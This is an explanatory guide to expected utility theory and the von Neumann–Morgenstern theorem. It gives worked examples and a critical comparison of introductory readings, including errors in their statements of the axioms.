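# Utility functions, preferences and decision theory: a guide to the introductory reading

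## Preferences, gambles and utility functions

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's preferences and beliefs affect its choices. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on one of them, usually a person. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox view in the field, a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is roughly the average of how much the agent wants each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. Economists, philosophers and statisticians use the theory. On LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, people mention utility functions in passing and tend to assume that everyone knows what they are.

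### Acts, states and outcomes

Suppose a homeowner can insure a $100,000 house against fire for $100. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88 and a co-author, 2013) takes this problem from a textbook and breaks it into acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the owner's options, which are to insure or not insure. The states are the ways the world might turn out that matter to the decision but that the owner does not choose, here fire or no fire. An act and a state together determine an outcome.

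| | No fire | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Insure | House kept, $100 spent | House lost, $99,900 in hand |
| Do not insure | House kept, nothing spent | House lost, nothing in hand |

(The $99,900 is the payout minus the premium.) In this framework, an act is a row of the table, a rule that gives one outcome for each state. The owner has to pick exactly one row. The table leaves out most of the world because it includes only states that affect which act the owner prefers.

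It is hard to decide how much a table should leave out. In the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma draws up a table of the same size for the decision whether to spend a year sailing the Caribbean in a boat that may not be seaworthy. She then concedes that it leaves out far too much, since she would also care exactly how much money she had for the year. A table that included everything would be too big to use, so people reason with coarse ones and hope to reach the same answer.

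The owner presumably ranks the four outcomes, from best to worst, as having the house and paying no premium, having the house less $100, having no house but $99,900, and having nothing. This ranking does not settle whether to insure, because insurance gives the better outcome if there is a fire and the worse one if there isn't. Ranking the acts also requires probabilities and a measure of how much better one outcome is than another.

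### Preferences that can be numbered

The definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) start from a single relation, "at least as preferred as", written ≽. So A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as desirable as B. Two more familiar relations follow from it:

- The agent *strictly prefers* A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- The agent is *indifferent* between A and B (A ~ B) when A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.

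Expected utility theorists require this relation to be complete and transitive. *Completeness* means that for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both), so the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, and never lacks a view. *Transitivity* means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires completeness.

A choice of pizza toppings illustrates what the two conditions make possible. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and onions to mushrooms. If we assign 3 to onions, 2 to pineapple and 1 to mushrooms, the preferred topping always has the higher number. These numbers form a utility function in the minimal sense of the term, which is an assignment of numbers to outcomes that gives preferred outcomes higher numbers.

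Now change one preference. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines a person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A utility function u for this person would need

u(onions) > u(pineapple) > u(mushrooms) > u(onions),

which makes the score for onions greater than itself. No numbers can do that.

In general, an agent's preferences over a finite set of options have a utility function of this thin kind exactly when they are complete and transitive. One way to find such a function is to score each option by how many options in the set it is at least as preferred as, including itself. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as preferred as everything that B is, so A's score cannot be lower. If the preference is strict, A's score is higher, because A's count includes A and B's does not. This method fails on the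 pizza cycle. Each topping is at least as preferred as itself and one other, so each scores 2, which wrongly implies that the person doesn't care which topping arrives.

Three toppings have six possible strict rankings, or thirteen if ties are allowed. All of them pass this test, so it doesn't favour any topping over another.

### Gambles

Few choices lead to a single known outcome, so decision theorists describe options as *lotteries*, also called gambles, which yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. For example, going without fire insurance is a lottery once the owner assigns a probability to a fire.

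The obvious way to value a lottery with money prizes is by its expected money value. Multiply each prize by its probability and add up the results. crazy88's FAQ has a case where this goes badly:

- Option A is $1 million for certain.
- Option B is a 50% chance of $3 million and a 50% chance of nothing.

The expected money value of A is $1 million, and that of B is 0.5 × $3 million + 0.5 × $0, or $1.5 million. Yet plenty of people would take the certain million, and this doesn't seem to be a mistake. The first million would change far more for someone with no savings than the next two would.

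*Expected utility* keeps the averaging and replaces the dollars. It is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Suppose that for this person $0 has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1,000 and $3 million has utility 1,500. Option A then has an expected utility of 1 × 1,000 = 1,000, and option B has 0.5 × 1,500 + 0.5 × 0 = 750, so the person should take the million. If the chance of winning $3 million were q instead of 0.5, the gamble's expected utility would be 1,500q, so it would be the better choice only if q were more than two thirds.

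The same arithmetic explains the insurance. Suppose the chance of a fire is 1 in 2,000 and the house is worth its $100,000 price. Insuring leaves the owner with $99,900 of property whatever happens. Not insuring leaves an expected $99,950, so the policy costs the owner $50 on average. But insuring has the higher expected utility whenever losing everything would be more than 2,000 times as bad for the owner as losing $100. The dollar loss is only 1,000 times as large, but someone with nothing else to live on could easily feel that it was much worse than that.

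### What the numbers carry

Multiplying every utility by a positive number a and then adding any number b does not change the ranking of the options. For example, doubling the utilities 0, 1,000 and 1,500 and adding 10 gives 10, 2,010 and 3,010. Option A then has an expected utility of 2,010 and option B has 0.5 × 3,010 + 0.5 × 10 = 1,510, so A still ranks first. The ranking stays the same because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so each expected utility EU becomes a × EU + b.

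Other changes do make a difference, even when they leave the ranking of the outcomes alone:

| | u($0) | u($1m) | u($3m) | EU of A | EU of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Doubled, plus 10 | 10 | 2,010 | 3,010 | 2,010 | 1,510 |
| Same order, new spacing | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

More money is better in all three rows, but the person in the last row prefers the gamble. That person values going from $1 million to $3 million twice as much as getting the first million, and so has different preferences about risk.

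On an *ordinal scale*, only the order of the numbers matters. On Mohs' scale of mineral hardness, for example, talc gets 1 and topaz 8 because topaz scratches talc, but any other increasing numbers would work. The pizza scores are ordinal too. On an *interval scale*, the relative sizes of the gaps also matter. In Celsius, for example, the step from 27°C to 29°C is as big as the step from 41°C to 43°C. Calculating expected utility requires an interval scale. In the first two rows, the utility gap between $1 million and $3 million is half the gap between nothing and $1 million. Thoma notes that these ratios of differences are the same in every acceptable set of utilities for a given agent.

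Ratios of the utilities themselves, such as "twice the utility", would make sense only on a *ratio scale*, which has a fixed zero, as length does. On an interval scale the choice of zero is arbitrary. Yudkowsky concludes that it is meaningless to ask how much utility you had scored by the end of your life, because adding a million to the total would change nothing about what you did.

We can find the spacing between a person's utilities by offering them lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the odds until they are indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.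 With Amsterdam at the bottom of the scale and Cardiff at the top, Bangkok is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. This method assumes that the person values lotteries by their expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem replaces that assumption with conditions on the preferences themselves.

### Options that lose to another option everywhere

Sometimes an agent can reject an option without using probabilities. A *dominated strategy* is an option that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. crazy88 and their co-author give the example of Jane, who is at a new restaurant and doesn't know whether the chef is good. A good chef would make her an excellent monkfish and a bad one a terrible monkfish, but either could make an edible hamburger. If she orders nothing, she goes hungry either way, so the hamburger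 dominates ordering nothing. It does not dominate the monkfish, which would be better with a good chef. In the fire-insurance table, neither act dominates the other.

The respects can be goods the agent wants, such as pizza and money, as well as states of the world. A person with the circular pizza preferences can pay a penny, make a round of swaps and end up with the slice they started with, which is worse than keeping the slice and the penny.

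The principle that one should never choose a dominated act is uncontroversial only where the act does not affect which state comes about. Suppose you are deciding whether to steal a coat, and the two states are that the police charge you with theft and that they don't. In either state you are better off with a coat than without one, so stealing dominates, even though it makes the charge much more likely.

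### How people should choose and how they do

Expected utility theory can be used as a *normative* theory of how an agent should choose or as a *descriptive* theory of how people do choose. It often fails as a descriptive theory. For example, people will sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket, though the money is gone either way. Such failures are evidence against the descriptive theory, but they don't settle whether people should have chosen otherwise. Decision theorists use a third term, *prescriptive*, for the practical work of helping real people choose better. crazy88's FAQ mentions evidence that some basic training in microeconomics makes people less likely to keep putting money into something because they have already spent money on it.

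Thoma explains that even when expected utility theory is read as normative, an act can be rational by its standard without the person having calculated anything. People who are bad at estimating utilities may do better with a rule of thumb.

A rational choice also doesn't have to turn out well, and an irrational one can. In 1700 Carl of Sweden led 8,000 men against a Russian army about ten times as large, and won because a blizzard blinded the Russians. His decision was right in the sense that the result was as good as he could have had, but it was irrational because he had no good reason to expect the blizzard.

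### Money, happiness and utilitarianism

The word "utility" misleads people in at least three ways. One is by suggesting that utility is money, which the million-dollar choice has already shown to be wrong. The relation between utility and money also varies from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives Daniel Bernoulli's example of a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and has an even chance of paying 20,000 or nothing. A rich man can sensibly buy it but a pauper cannot, although the odds and prizes are the same for both.

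Utility can't have diminishing returns, though people sometimes wonder whether it does after learning that money does. The wiki entry *utility function* on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, explains that utility is the unit in which we measure the diminishing. By definition, an agent wants a gain of 10 units of utility twice as much as a gain of 5.

Utility is not happiness either, though the early utilitarians used the word for pleasure and the absence of pain. Thoma points out that if decision theorists still used it that way, rationality would require everyone to maximise their own expected pleasure, and it could never be rational to make someone else happy at one's own expense. Modern decision theorists put no such limit on what an agent may prefer. If a parent would rather die than let their child die, their utility function assigns a higher number to the outcome where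 the child survives than to the one where the parent does. The parent wants the child to survive and isn't pursuing some further thing called utility.

Theorists disagree about what the numbers stand for. Some think they measure something real in the agent's mind, the strength of its desires. Others treat them as a convenient way to record which options the agent prefers, so an agent whose preferences break the rules has no utilities. The calculations above are the same on either view.

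Utilitarianism, finally, is a moral theory. In its classic form, the right thing to do is to bring about the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. Expected utility theory has no such requirement, and utilities as defined here cannot even be added across people without a further assumption. Suppose two friends both assign 0 to Amsterdam, 0.75 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff, and have one ticket to Cardiff and one to Bangkok to share between them. The total is 1.75 whoever goes to Cardiff. Multiplying the first friend's numbers by 10 doesn't change that friend's preferences, but the total is now 10.75 if the first friend goes to Cardiff and 8.5 if the second does. To say which arrangement is better, a utilitarian needs some basis other than the friends' preferences for comparing their utilities.

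## The introductions, what each covers and where each has errors

LessWrong's introductory material on utility functions consists mostly of a handful of forum posts written between 2009 and 2017. Philosophers cover the same material at greater length in encyclopedia entries and textbooks, several of which are free. The posts are quicker to read but less reliable, and some of their mistakes concern the axioms, the conditions that an agent's preferences have to meet.

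### Forum posts

Yudkowsky wrote *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* in 2017 for Arbital, a website for mathematical explanations. It takes about half an hour to read and needs only arithmetic and a little algebra. He argues that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will end up wasting something it wants. He never mentions the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the best-known proof that preferences meeting certain axioms amount to maximising expected utility. A reviewer on LessWrong defends the omission, arguing that theorems by Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage are more relevant and that people who know only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem tend to misjudge what the debate is about. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know how to turn Wald's theorem into a simple demonstration.

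LessWrong's wiki page *VNM Theorem*, last edited in September 2020, is a two-minute read on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It lists the four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) and twenty posts for further reading, but has no proof and no argument for accepting the axioms.

Benya's *Why you must maximize expected utility*, from December 2012, gives some of the argument and takes 21 minutes to read, by LessWrong's estimate. Benya concentrates on independence, the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which of the two is preferred. Readers need to be comfortable with set notation and to accept already that beliefs should follow the laws of probability. Benya doesn't think rationality requires continuity, and shows in a mathematical appendix that without it the agent still has a utility function, but only for its most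 important concern.

Academian's *VNM expected utility theory* (2010) is a ten-minute post about how to interpret the VNM theorem. It doesn't list the axioms or sketch the proof, so it's a poor place to start. It is useful afterwards because it goes through six things that people wrongly take VNM utilities to be, such as a measure of well-being or a prediction of what real people will do. Academian also includes a condition that other introductions tend to skip, which is that the proof works only if the agent doesn't care where the randomness comes from. A parent who would rather toss a coin to decide which child gets the family's spare car than choose the child directly doesn't meet this condition.

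Armstrong's *Money pumping* (2009) is the shortest post with proofs. LessWrong estimates a reading time of five minutes, but following the proofs takes longer. Armstrong argues that certain series of losing trades are possible exactly when an agent violates transitivity or independence.

The FAQ by crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog on LessWrong) covers far more than any of these. Its eleven parts include decision tables, rules for choosing without probabilities, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and basic probability theory. The last part, by far the longest, covers Newcomb's problem (what to choose when someone has already predicted your choice) and the rival theories proposed for it. The FAQ was last updated in March 2013, so it stops at timeless decision theory and doesn't cover functional decision theory. LessWrong's decision theory page describes functional decision theory as the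 latest theory from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but doesn't explain it either.

### Encyclopedia entries and textbooks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has three relevant entries. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson wrote one of them, *Decision Theory*, in 2015 and revised it substantially in August 2025. It has about 148,000 characters and takes more than an hour and a half to read, not counting time spent thinking about the formulas. Steele and Stefánsson begin with what a preference is, build up to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and go on to Savage's and Richard Jeffrey's versions of the theory, in which the agent's probabilities also come from its preferences. They assume completeness through most of the entry and reconsider it in the fifth section, on challenges to the theory.

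The other two entries share the main title *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. R. A. Briggs's entry on expected utility (2014) defines it and covers the arguments for it, the objections and the applications. Lara Buchak's entry on rivals to expected utility (2022) takes about an hour to read. Buchak sorts the challenges to expected utility into four kinds: infinite value, goods that people cannot compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. She restates the axioms in her opening pages, but too quickly for someone who has never seen them.

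Jonathan Weisberg's *Odds & Ends* (2019) is the gentlest of the free textbooks. It teaches probability from the beginning, with many diagrams, and then expected utility. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of university lecture notes with exercises, covers more philosophy, particularly what beliefs and desires have to be like for numbers to measure them. Bert Baumgaertner calls his book a conceptual introduction. Its *Preface and Prerequisites* starts from lists of pros and cons, and describes decision theory as the study of strategies that can justify a choice even if it turns out badly.

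Martin Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* (2009, second edition 2017) also covers game theory and group decisions. It is not free. Much of the FAQ by crazy88 and Muehlhauser comes from the first edition, including several examples, so someone who has read the book carefully can skip most of the FAQ before the part on Newcomb's problem.

Little of the introductory material is new. The most substantial recent addition is the 2025 revision of Steele and Stefánsson's entry. The most recent self-described introduction on LessWrong's list is a ten-minute post from February 2025 by the user Babić on evidential decision theory, one of the positions in the debate over Newcomb's problem. In August 2026, Vasco Grilo posted a link on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title of Peter Hammond's 1988 paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, which is not for beginners.

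### The texts compared

| Text | Author and date | Length | Mathematics | Case for expected utility | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* | Yudkowsky, 2017 | 30 minutes | Arithmetic, some algebra | Inconsistent choices waste what the agent wants | Completeness, continuity |
| *Decision Theory FAQ* | crazy88 and Muehlhauser, 2013 | Eleven parts | Arithmetic, some algebra | Axioms | A positive argument for independence |
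| *Why you must maximize expected utility* | Benya, 2012 | 21 minutes | Sets, vectors | Axioms | Where probabilities come from |
| *VNM expected utility theory* | Academian, 2010 | 10 minutes | Some symbols | Axioms, which the reader has to look up | The axioms and the proof |
| *Money pumping* | Armstrong, 2009 | 5 minutes, plus proofs | Short proofs | Inconsistent preferences allow losing trades | An argument for completeness |
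| LessWrong's wiki page | Last edit 2020 | 2 minutes | Symbols | Axioms | Proof, reasons |
| *Decision Theory* | Steele and Stefánsson, 2015, revised 2025 | Over 90 minutes | Algebra, sums | Axioms, with and without given probabilities | Most of the proofs |
| *Expected Utility* | Briggs, 2014 | One long article | Algebra, sums | Long-run results, axioms | Detail on rival theories |
| *Rivals to Expected Utility* | Buchak, 2022 | 1 hour | Algebra, sums | Axioms, in brief | A slow explanation of the basics |
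| *Odds & Ends* | Weisberg, 2019 | Book | School algebra | Worked examples | Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem |
| *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* | Schwarz, lecture notes | Book | Algebra, short proofs | Preferences, several routes | Group decisions |
| *An Introduction to Decision Theory* | Peterson, 2009, second edition 2017 | Book | Algebra, some proofs | Long-run results, axioms | Recent work |

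The reading times are rough. Those for Benya, Academian and Armstrong are LessWrong's own, and the others assume about 240 words a minute.

### Mistakes in the axioms

The wiki's version of independence is wrong in a way that is easy to miss. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. In the notation of the previous section, LessWrong requires that for any C and any p from 0 to 1,

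A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

If p is 0, both mixtures are C. C is at least as preferred as itself, so the right-hand side is true whatever A and B are. The axiom therefore requires A ≽ B for every A and B, which only an agent that is indifferent between everything could satisfy. Excluding p = 0, as Buchak does, fixes the error.

Buchak's own entry has a misprint with the same effect. Her completeness axiom for acts reads "f ≽ g or f ≽ g", where the second half should be g ≽ f. Taken literally, it makes every act at least as good as every other. A little earlier, her statement of the theorem that derives probabilities from preferences refers to lotteries instead of acts, which is wrong because a lottery's probabilities are already given. Her axioms for lotteries are correct, so readers can use those for reference.

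The wiki page and crazy88's FAQ share a subtler problem. They state transitivity only for strict preference (if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), which isn't enough. For example, an agent might prefer apples to oranges but be indifferent between bananas and either one. It prefers one lottery to another only when both give the same chance of a banana and the first gives a higher chance of an apple. It is indifferent between any other two lotteries.

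This agent never breaks strict transitivity, since a chain of strict preferences can only run through lotteries with the same chance of a banana. It satisfies the other three axioms too, once we have excluded p = 0. But it has no utility function. Its indifference would require

u(apple) = u(banana) = u(orange),

and its preference for apples requires u(apple) > u(orange). The version of transitivity in terms of ≽ rules this agent out, because it has orange ≽ banana and banana ≽ apple but not orange ≽ apple. Armstrong ran into the same confusion of > with ≥ in Wikipedia's list of axioms in 2009, and corrected it before using them.

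### Conclusions that are wider than the arguments

Armstrong's opening summary is that you are open to money pumps (series of trades that leave you paying for what you already had) only to the extent that you deviate from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The post's two theorems are narrower because they assume completeness. This matters when an agent has A ≽ B and B ≽ C but not A ≽ C. If its preferences are complete, it must strictly prefer C to A, which closes the loop of trades. If they are incomplete, it may have no view about A and C, and may refuse the trade that would close the loop. So the post contains no argument for having complete preferences. Later readers have missed this. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* (2017) presents Armstrong's result as a proof that resisting such trades is necessary and sufficient for all the axioms except continuity.

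Armstrong originally also assumed continuity. After a discussion with a reader, he added a note that the results hold without it, given a slightly different wording of independence.

One of Armstrong's claims is false as stated. He considers a stricter kind of money pump, in which the agent must prefer what it gets in every trade to what it gives up, and claims that an agent is immune to it if *and only if* its strict preferences are transitive. He proves only that transitivity gives immunity, and the converse is false. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C has intransitive strict preferences, yet it is immune. Starting with C, it will trade for B and then for A, but it won't trade A for C because that would be no improvement. The error doesn't affect his main result, which also allows trades the agent is indifferent to.

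Yudkowsky's essay has a similar gap between its headline and its contents, which he acknowledges. Partway through, he presents a result about a hospital budget as "one coherence theorem". In his conclusion, he concedes that his demonstrations are not professional-grade theorems, and he correctly adds in a footnote that the essay contains no actual theorem, only intuitive reasons to expect one.

The hospital result shows why this matters. Robert, an administrator with a fixed budget, wants to save as many lives as possible. Yudkowsky argues that Robert must then act as if he put one consistent price on a life. Suppose, though, that Robert has $10 million and these options:

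- one programme that saves 7 lives for $6 million
- two programmes that each save 5 lives for $5 million

If Robert buys the first programme, he saves 7 people and can't use the remaining $4 million. If he buys the other two, he saves 10. So he should turn down lives at about $857,000 each and pay $1 million each instead, and no single price per life is consistent with both decisions. Yudkowsky warns that the result requires options that are small compared with the budget. But he also claims that even when the last purchase fits badly, Robert still buys all the best options he can afford at his price, which is false in this example.

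The omission of completeness is more serious. The person in Yudkowsky's pizza example always either prefers one topping or, in another footnote, is indifferent. Yudkowsky never considers someone who neither prefers one topping nor is indifferent, and he doesn't discuss continuity. Yet he concludes that failing to look like an expected utility maximiser *always* means following a dominated strategy. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that the theorems people cite do not establish this kind of conclusion.

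Benya is more careful about continuity but also assumes completeness. Part of what Benya means by steering the future in a consistent direction is that the agent can rank all its options from best to worst. The post contains little that would persuade someone who doubts that a rational agent must have such a ranking.

### Readers' complaints about the FAQ

crazy88 and Muehlhauser asked readers to report errors, and readers reported plenty. Several of them found a wrong figure in the Allais example, a pair of choices in which many people seem to violate independence. The current text has these options:

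- 1A: $24,000 for certain
- 1B: a 33/34 chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing
- 2A: a 34% chance of $24,000, otherwise nothing
- 2B: a 33% chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing

The example works only if each option in the second pair is a 34% chance of playing the corresponding option in the first. This holds because 34% of a certainty is 34%, and 34% of 33/34 is 33%. Originally, the prize in 2A was $27,000, the same as in 2B, but with a better chance of winning. Choosing 2B would have been a simple blunder, and the example would have had nothing to do with independence. The complaint was correct, and the figure has been fixed, along with a sentence that ranked an option with an expected utility of 750 above one with 1,000.

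Two readers noticed that the prisoner's dilemma has a 25-year sentence in its text and a 20-year one in its table. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, since both are longer than the ten years the prisoner would get by confessing.

The complaint about gambler's ruin is harder to judge. In the disputed example, two people with $100 each bet $1 at a time on a fair coin. The example is meant to show that maximising expected utility need not pay off in the long run if you can go broke on the way. A reader objected that gambler's ruin doesn't apply when the players start with equal amounts.

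Gambler's ruin applies even when both players start with the same amount. In a fair coin-flipping game with $1 stakes, a player with a dollars facing an opponent with b dollars eventually goes broke with probability b/(a + b). If both start with $100, this probability is one half for each player. One of them will go broke with probability 1, after an average of a × b = 10,000 flips. This is still certain when the fortunes are unequal, but the poorer player is more likely to be the one who loses. Against an opponent with $900, a player with $100 goes broke nine times out of ten.

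The example is still a bad one, because it uses a fair bet. It assumes that utility rises in proportion to money, so betting has the same expected utility as not betting. Expected utility theory therefore doesn't tell anyone to play, and a player who goes broke is no evidence against it. A favourable bet would make the point. Suppose a player stakes everything they have, at double or nothing, on each flip of a coin that lands their way 60% of the time. Their expected wealth grows by 20% a round, so with this utility function the theory tells them to keep playing. After 20 rounds, the chance that they have any money left is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000.

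The FAQ has two further faults that could confuse someone who moves on to other books. It uses "decision under uncertainty" for choices where the probabilities are known, which most economists call decisions under risk. It also describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms as the first in decision theory, although Frank Ramsey had sketched a set in 1926.

### What to read with an hour, a weekend or a month

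The first two sections of Steele and Stefánsson's entry, followed by Yudkowsky's essay, make a good introduction for a reader with an hour. Steele and Stefánsson state completeness openly and explain why many philosophers doubt it, which prepares the reader to notice that Yudkowsky never argues for it. His examples are livelier, which will be welcome after two sections of definitions. The wiki page is a poor choice for a beginner, even one in a hurry, because a beginner can't be expected to spot what is wrong with its axioms.

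A weekend is long enough to read all of Steele and Stefánsson's entry, which should come first because it makes everything else easier. Benya comes next, for the fullest defence of independence among the posts, followed by Academian, for what the resulting numbers don't mean. Yudkowsky and Armstrong are best read after that, together with *There are no coherence theorems*, which criticises their arguments and makes little sense without them. Buchak's entry is a good place to finish because it covers the rival theories. Apart from the criticism, this takes about four hours at normal reading speed, or more realistically about eight for anyone who works through the formulas. The last part of the FAQ is worth adding for readers who came to the subject because of Newcomb's problem.

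**With a month**, a reader can work through a textbook. Schwarz's notes are the best choice for most people because they have exercises, and it is easy to accept an axiom without being able to use it. A reader who is rusty on probability should spend the first week on Weisberg. Peterson suits someone who also wants game theory, or choice without probabilities. The last week is best kept for Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a short academic book. Gustafsson defends money-pump arguments for completeness (which Armstrong's post assumes), transitivity and independence, and admits that he has only something close to one for continuity. He also answers the objection that an agent could avoid the losses by looking ahead. The book is too demanding for someone who has only read the posts.

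## The axiomatic case for expected utility

Early in the twentieth century, many economists came to doubt that utilities were more than a ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should record only which of two things a person prefers. In the 1930s, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen wanted to remove numerical utility from economics altogether. These doubts also threatened expected utility, which depends on more than the order of the numbers.

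Frank Ramsey had already answered this in 1926 by looking at people's choices between gambles as well as between sure things. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They showed that if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions, we can give each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number.

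### The theorem

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. In the mixture pA + (1 − p)C, A and C may themselves be lotteries. There are four axioms:

- *Completeness*: A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent always has a view.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. In words, a small enough chance of C doesn't spoil A, and a small enough chance of A doesn't make up for C.
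- *Independence*: for any C and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. In words, a shared third lottery doesn't affect the preference.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

Schwarz adds a fifth axiom, *reduction*, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries that give the same prizes with the same overall probabilities, even if one has more stages. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw would violate it. Most writers don't list reduction because they define a lottery as a set of final probabilities, so the two lotteries count as the same lottery.

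### Building the utility function

Suppose a job applicant will end up with a permanent post, a two-year contract or no job, and prefers them in that order. We want to find her utilities.

The argument starts with the best and worst outcomes, b and w. Any finite set of outcomes has them if preferences are complete and transitive, though there may be ties. (An agent that is indifferent between b and w is indifferent between everything, and we can give every outcome the same number.) Let M(p) be the gamble pb + (1 − p)w. For the applicant, this is a chance p of the permanent post and otherwise no job.

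Independence implies that the agent always prefers a higher chance of b. Since b ≻ w, mixing each with w gives M(p) ≻ w for any p above 0. For any lower chance q, we can turn M(p) into M(q) by replacing a fraction 1 − q/p of it with w. Since w is worse than M(p), M(q) is also worse than M(p) by independence.

Next, take any outcome X and raise p from 0 to 1. The gamble starts out no better than X and ends up no worse. By completeness, the agent can compare the two at every p, so there is a borderline chance p\* below which it prefers X and above which it prefers the gamble. Continuity guarantees a tie at the borderline. Suppose the agent preferred M(p\*) to X. By continuity, it would still prefer the gamble after we mixed in a small enough chance of w. But the mixture is a gamble with p below p\*, so the agent must prefer X to it, which is a contradiction. Similar reasoning, mixing in b instead,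 shows that it can't prefer X to M(p\*) either. So X ~ M(p\*), and we set u(X) = p\*.

This gives b a utility of 1 and w a utility of 0. If the applicant is indifferent between the contract and a 70% chance of the permanent post, the contract has a utility of 0.7.

Finally, take any lottery and replace each outcome in it with the gamble between b and w that the agent finds equally good. By independence, each swap leaves the agent indifferent, and by transitivity the agent is indifferent between the lottery we started with and the one we end up with. The only prizes left are b and w. By reduction we can multiply out the stages, and the overall chance of b is

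p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

which is the expected utility of the original lottery. So every lottery is exactly as good as a gamble whose chance of the best outcome equals the lottery's expected utility. Since the agent always wants a higher chance of b, it prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

### A worked example

The applicant can sign up with one of two recruitment agencies. With the small agency, she has a 50% chance of getting the contract straight away, and otherwise gets an interview that leads to the permanent post 40% of the time. With the large agency, she has a 60% chance of reaching a final round, where she is equally likely to get the permanent post or the contract. Both are compound gambles, so we first multiply out the stages:

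| | Permanent post (u = 1) | Contract (u = 0.7) | No job (u = 0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small agency | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55 |
| Large agency | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.21 = 0.51 |

She prefers the small agency, which to her is as good as a 55% chance of the permanent post, while the large agency is as good as a 51% chance. If the contract's utility had been below 0.5, she would have preferred the large agency.

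The choice of 0 and 1 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. Suppose some other function v also ranks every lottery correctly by its expected value. Since X ~ M(u(X)), v has to give both the same value, so

v(X) = u(X)v(b) + (1 − u(X))v(w) = v(w) + [v(b) − v(w)] × u(X).

So v is u multiplied by the positive number v(b) − v(w), plus v(w). If we set no job at 10 and the permanent post at 30, for example, the contract has to be 10 + 20 × 0.7 = 24, because any other number would rank some lotteries wrongly.

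### Steering the future

None of this shows that an agent's preferences *should* satisfy the axioms. Many defenders of the axioms appeal to money pumps. Benya was impressed by these arguments but not convinced, because an agent could perhaps limit its violations to situations where nobody can exploit it.

In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Benya instead treats the axioms as conditions for steering the future in a consistent direction. Suppose you want to save as many lives as possible and have to choose between two rescue plans at 12:01. It would be odd if the better plan depended on whether you could also have chosen at 11:59, even if nobody could exploit this to make money from you.

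Benya defines an outcome as everything about the history of the world that the agent ultimately cares about. The agent can therefore care about almost anything, as long as it is a feature of the world and not just of which agent is in control. Two AIs with the same preferences and beliefs would conflict if each cared about being the one able to blow up the Earth. In another of Benya's examples, a manager called Alice decides not to recommend Bob for a project he would love, because her own team needs him, and then feels that she owes him a larger bonus. Benya doesn't call this irrational, but Alice has to work out whether what she wants is a feature of the world, such as the company compensating people it has held back.

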